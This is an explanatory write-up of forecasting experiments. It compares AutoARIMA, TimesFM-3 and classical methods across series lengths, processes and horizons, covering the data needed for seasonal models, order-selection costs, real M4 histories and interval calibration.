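The worst result in the table is for data generated by a SARIMA process. With two years of monthly observations, AutoARIMA's error was 2.22 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, and it chose a seasonal model for none of the 200 series. It most often chose ARIMA(2,0,1), whose forecast reverts to the mean while the actual series continues its yearly cycle.

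The amount of usable data explains why. This process takes one seasonal difference and then relates each difference to the one a year earlier. Twenty-four observations give 12 seasonal differences, no two of them a year apart, so they provide practically no information about the seasonal coefficient. Forty-eight observations give 24 pairs of differences a year apart, and 200 give 176.

On short series, the software also rules out the seasonal form in advance. The R version of Hyndman and Khandakar's procedure takes no seasonal difference from a series of two cycles or fewer. It also limits the number of seasonal AR terms, and of seasonal MA terms, to a third of the number of cycles, rounded down, so a series with fewer than three full cycles gets neither. The Python software used in the simulation follows the same procedure, and R gave almost the same result.

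| Method | 24 (2 cycles) | 48 (4 cycles) | 96 (8 cycles) | 200 (nearly 17 cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.60 | 1.72 | 2.41 | 1.09 |
| Theta | 4.15 | 1.94 | 2.91 | 4.16 |

With four cycles (four years) of data from the SARIMA process, AutoARIMA chose a seasonal form every time. From that length on, its MASE was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Compared with the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous year's values, its MASE was less than 1% lower at four cycles, 12% lower at eight and 16% lower at nearly 17.

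TimesFM-3 never beat the seasonal naive forecast on this process. Giving it the month of the year as an extra input raised its error in seven of the eight seasonal combinations. Theta got worse with more data because it estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, while the pattern in this process drifts. The score of 2.41 for exponential smoothing at 96 observations came from a software fault, since R's version scored 1.04 on the same series.

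Exponential smoothing also did poorly on short series from the fifth process, even though that process was itself exponential smoothing. At 24 observations, the automatic version had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast. From 48 observations on, AutoARIMA was slightly more accurate than exponential smoothing. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that a model must be *estimable* from the series at hand, and that being correctly specified is not enough.

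However, the 2.22 depends on a seasonal naive benchmark that needs no estimates but is given the period, 12. In a later version of the experiment, with randomly drawn coefficients, the classical methods had to test for seasonality themselves. The test needs at least three cycles, so with 24 observations the naive method treated the series as non-seasonal, and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. AutoARIMA's MASE stayed at 2.30. TimesFM-3 was now the best method, at 1.45, and AutoARIMA's error was about 1.6 times as large.

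AutoARIMA kept its advantage over TimesFM-3 at four or more cycles when the coefficients were drawn at random, with a median lead of 21 to 26%. Outliers weakened this advantage. When about 3% of the past values were badly wrong, AutoARIMA led at only two of the three lengths, by 15% and 5%.

Published minimums are lower than four cycles. *Know your time series*, a textbook chapter, gives the minimum for seasonal exponential smoothing as 17 months of monthly data or nine quarters. Those figures come from *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, in which Hyndman and Kostenko (2007) warn that the minimum may not be enough for adequate seasonal estimates, because noisier data need more. Consistent with this, even with 24 months of data, the software in the simulation fitted a seasonal exponential smoothing model to fewer than 9% of the SARIMA series and to none of the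 others.

Software has reason to be cautious here because, according to the same textbook chapter, a forecaster with too little data is much more likely to find a season that does not exist than to miss a real one. Modelling a season usually takes m − 1 parameters, or 11 for monthly data, and R-bloggers' *Fitting models to short time series* suggests Fourier terms to reduce that number. A model with a seasonal difference and no other seasonal terms has no seasonal coefficient to estimate. The software chose this form for Portuguese toy sales and forecast Christmas sales well with fewer than three years of data.

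The simulated seasonal series are all monthly. The argument about pairs of values one cycle apart applies to any period, but the simulation doesn't show whether four cycles is also the right number for weekly or hourly data.

### What it costs to choose the orders

On short non-seasonal series, AutoARIMA uses the right model family and has enough data to fit it, but it still did slightly worse than TimesFM-3. To find out why, Ebrahim and colleagues later added a version of ARIMA that is given the true orders and estimates only the coefficients.

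For an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.7, a forecaster who knew the process exactly would have a MASE of about 1.23 over 12 steps. With 24 observations, an ARIMA model given the true orders scored 1.35 and AutoARIMA scored 1.49. Estimating the coefficients therefore raised the error by roughly 10%, though some of that comes from the noisy denominator of the MASE on short series, and choosing the orders raised it by another 10%. Across the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, order selection at this length raised the error by 10 to 14%. With 200 observations of the AR(1) process, AutoARIMA scored 1.27, within about 3% of the theoretical limit of 1.23.

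The version with the true orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations of ARIMA process and length. One of those, the SARIMA process with 24 observations, means little because most of the fits failed to converge. Analysts never know the true orders, so this version can't be used in practice, but it measures how much accuracy is lost by not knowing them.

Automatic selection often misses the true orders, even in long series. In freerangestats.info's *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (2015), Ellis generated AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.5 and ran Hyndman's software on them. The software chose an AR(1) model for 29% of series with 20 observations and 41% of those with 10,240. For an ARMA(3,3) process, it never chose the true orders in 5,000 attempts.

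Choosing the wrong order does little harm with plenty of data, because different orders can describe nearly the same behaviour. If an analyst fits an MA(1) to a very long AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.5, the one-step error is only about 3% larger than the true model's. In short series, however, the extra coefficients are badly estimated. *Forecasting very short time series*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, applies the software to the 144 series from the first M-competition with fewer than 20 observations. The software chose models with at most one parameter for 127 of them. The same section finds no justification for the common rule that ARIMA needs at least 30 observations, since the number needed depends on the noise and on how many parameters the model has.

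For the process with a drift, AutoARIMA's error with 24 observations was 20% larger than that of the no-change forecast, although the data came from an ARIMA model. The true drift is 0.3 per step, but the average of 23 changes in this process has a standard error of about 1.1. A trend estimated from so few changes is therefore mostly noise, and the resulting error grows with each step of the forecast. With 96 observations, AutoARIMA's error was about 4% smaller than that of the no-change forecast.

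### Shortening real histories

Ebrahim and colleagues used competition data to check whether short histories cause the same damage in real series. They cut each of the 1,000 monthly M4 series they had rescored to its last 24, 48 or 96 months and forecast the same 18 months each time. The table gives the MASE, with the scale held constant so that only the length of the history changes.

| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
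|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Mean of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

AutoARIMA's error was 25% larger with two years of data than with the full history, and four years of data removed two thirds of that difference. Its gap to TimesFM-3 shrank from 12% to 1%. These results fit the simulation, but the comparison with the seasonal naive forecast does not. With two cycles of simulated SARIMA data, AutoARIMA's error was more than twice that of the seasonal naive forecast, whereas on the M4 series AutoARIMA was 10% better. Real monthly series trend more strongly than the simulated ones, which puts the seasonal naive forecast at a disadvantage.

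The simulation is generally a poor guide to individual series. For each M4 series, Ebrahim and colleagues used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how AutoARIMA would compare with TimesFM-3. The correlation between the predictions and the results was only 0.06. The nine processes with fixed coefficients resembled only about half of the M4 series, and the version with random coefficients resembled about three quarters.

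### Breaks, plateaus, gaps and turbulence

Three of the processes lie outside every classical family, and a fourth breaks only the assumption of constant variance.

In the break process, the level jumps by ten times the noise 70% of the way through the history. AutoARIMA's forecasts recovered about as well as TimesFM-3's, with accuracy within 1% at 24 and 200 observations and 6 to 12% worse at lengths in between. Its intervals stayed too wide because the jump inflated the estimated variance, as the closed borders of 2020 did. The 80% intervals contained nearly 99% of later values and were about twice as wide as TimesFM-3's.

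In the growth process, the series climbs along an S-shaped curve to a plateau. AutoARIMA's error was a fifth of the no-change forecast's on the shortest series, which was still rising steeply, but 8% higher than the no-change forecast's on the longest, which had almost flattened. Its worst result outside the two-cycle series came from this process at 96 observations, where its error was 1.62 times Theta's.

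In the intermittent process, sales occur in 30% of periods and average five units when they occur, so mean demand is 1.5 units per period. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 26% below AutoARIMA's, but a forecast of zero in every period had a lower MASE than either. The mean absolute error is 1.5 for always forecasting zero and about 2.1 for always forecasting the mean, so absolute error is lower for a forecast that would leave the shop permanently out of stock. By squared error, AutoARIMA beat TimesFM-3 at every length, and the average of past demand did about as well as AutoARIMA or better.

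GARCH errors made almost no difference to the point forecasts. AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 were within 1% of each other with 48 or more observations. Under GARCH errors, AutoARIMA's 80% intervals contained 76% of later values, compared with 78% for the AR(1) process with constant variance, so most of the shortfall comes from short samples rather than GARCH.

### Forty-eight steps ahead

The main experiment forecasts only one seasonal cycle ahead. In a later test, Ebrahim and colleagues regenerated the processes and forecast 48 steps, or four years of monthly data. They summarised each method by its worst ratio, the largest multiple of the best method's error that it reached in any combination of process and length. The table leaves out the growth process.

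| Method | Steps 1–12 | Steps 13–24 | Steps 25–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.49 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.66 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| Theta | 4.65 | 3.66 | 6.27 |

Judged by its worst case, TimesFM-3 was the safer choice for the first two years, and AutoARIMA was safer after that. AutoARIMA's ratio fell because the methods that did best in the first year lost more of their advantage, while every method's errors grew. In the typical combination, TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method at steps 25 to 48 (6% above it, against 9% for AutoARIMA). The worst case also depends on which methods and processes are in the experiment, and the researchers defined this measure only after fixing the original design.

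Ebrahim and colleagues left out the growth process because with 200 observations the longer test moves the whole plateau into the history, so the series is already flat when the forecast starts. The series stayed near 200, but by step 48 the foundation models' average forecasts were 128 from TimesFM-3, 98 from its predecessor TimesFM-2.5, and 146 from Chronos-2. The researchers could not establish why. Over the 48 steps, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37. AutoARIMA's was 2.51, more than twice the 1.11 of the no-change forecast, which repeats the last value.

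Prediction intervals also became less reliable at longer horizons. Averaged over all nine processes, AutoARIMA's 80% intervals contained 76% of the actual values in the first 12 steps and 72% in steps 25 to 48. TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 79% to 76%. Coverage differed widely between processes, and in these averages, intervals that are far too wide after a break offset others that are too narrow.

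### Calibration by horizon on real data

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the calibration of five foundation models, AutoARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS on six real datasets, from hourly counts of online reviews to monthly patent filings. Their measure takes the gap between each quantile's level and the percentage of outcomes that fall below it, then averages this gap over nine quantiles. For example, if 17% of outcomes fall below a forecast's 10% quantile, the gap is 7 points.

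Up to 64 steps ahead, the foundation models had average gaps of 1 to 8 points on five of the datasets. All the methods did badly on patents. The gaps mostly widened with the horizon, but on reviews, shop sales and crime reports they were about 5 points or less at step 64.

At 256 steps, how a model produces its long-range forecasts mattered more. Some foundation models forecast a limited block of steps at a time and feed their own forecasts back in as data, and all of these became overconfident. Longer blocks helped, and so did simulating many possible paths instead of a few. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole range without feeding anything back, were better calibrated. ARIMA also reuses its own forecasts, but its interval formula keeps the uncertainty that the block-by-block models partly lose.

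Adler's results for ARIMA are hard to accept. Its average gaps were 13 to 25 points, and except on patents its intervals were much too wide, the opposite of the simulation result. Even on pure random noise, where ARIMA's point forecasts were the best of any method, the intervals were twice the proper width, so an 80% interval would contain about 99% of the values. A correct model fitted to more than a thousand observations of constant noise should estimate the variance almost perfectly. The most likely cause is an error in converting ARIMA's output into quantiles. Ebrahim and colleagues used the same software library and found intervals slightly too narrow, so the ARIMA half of the calibration study should carry little weight.
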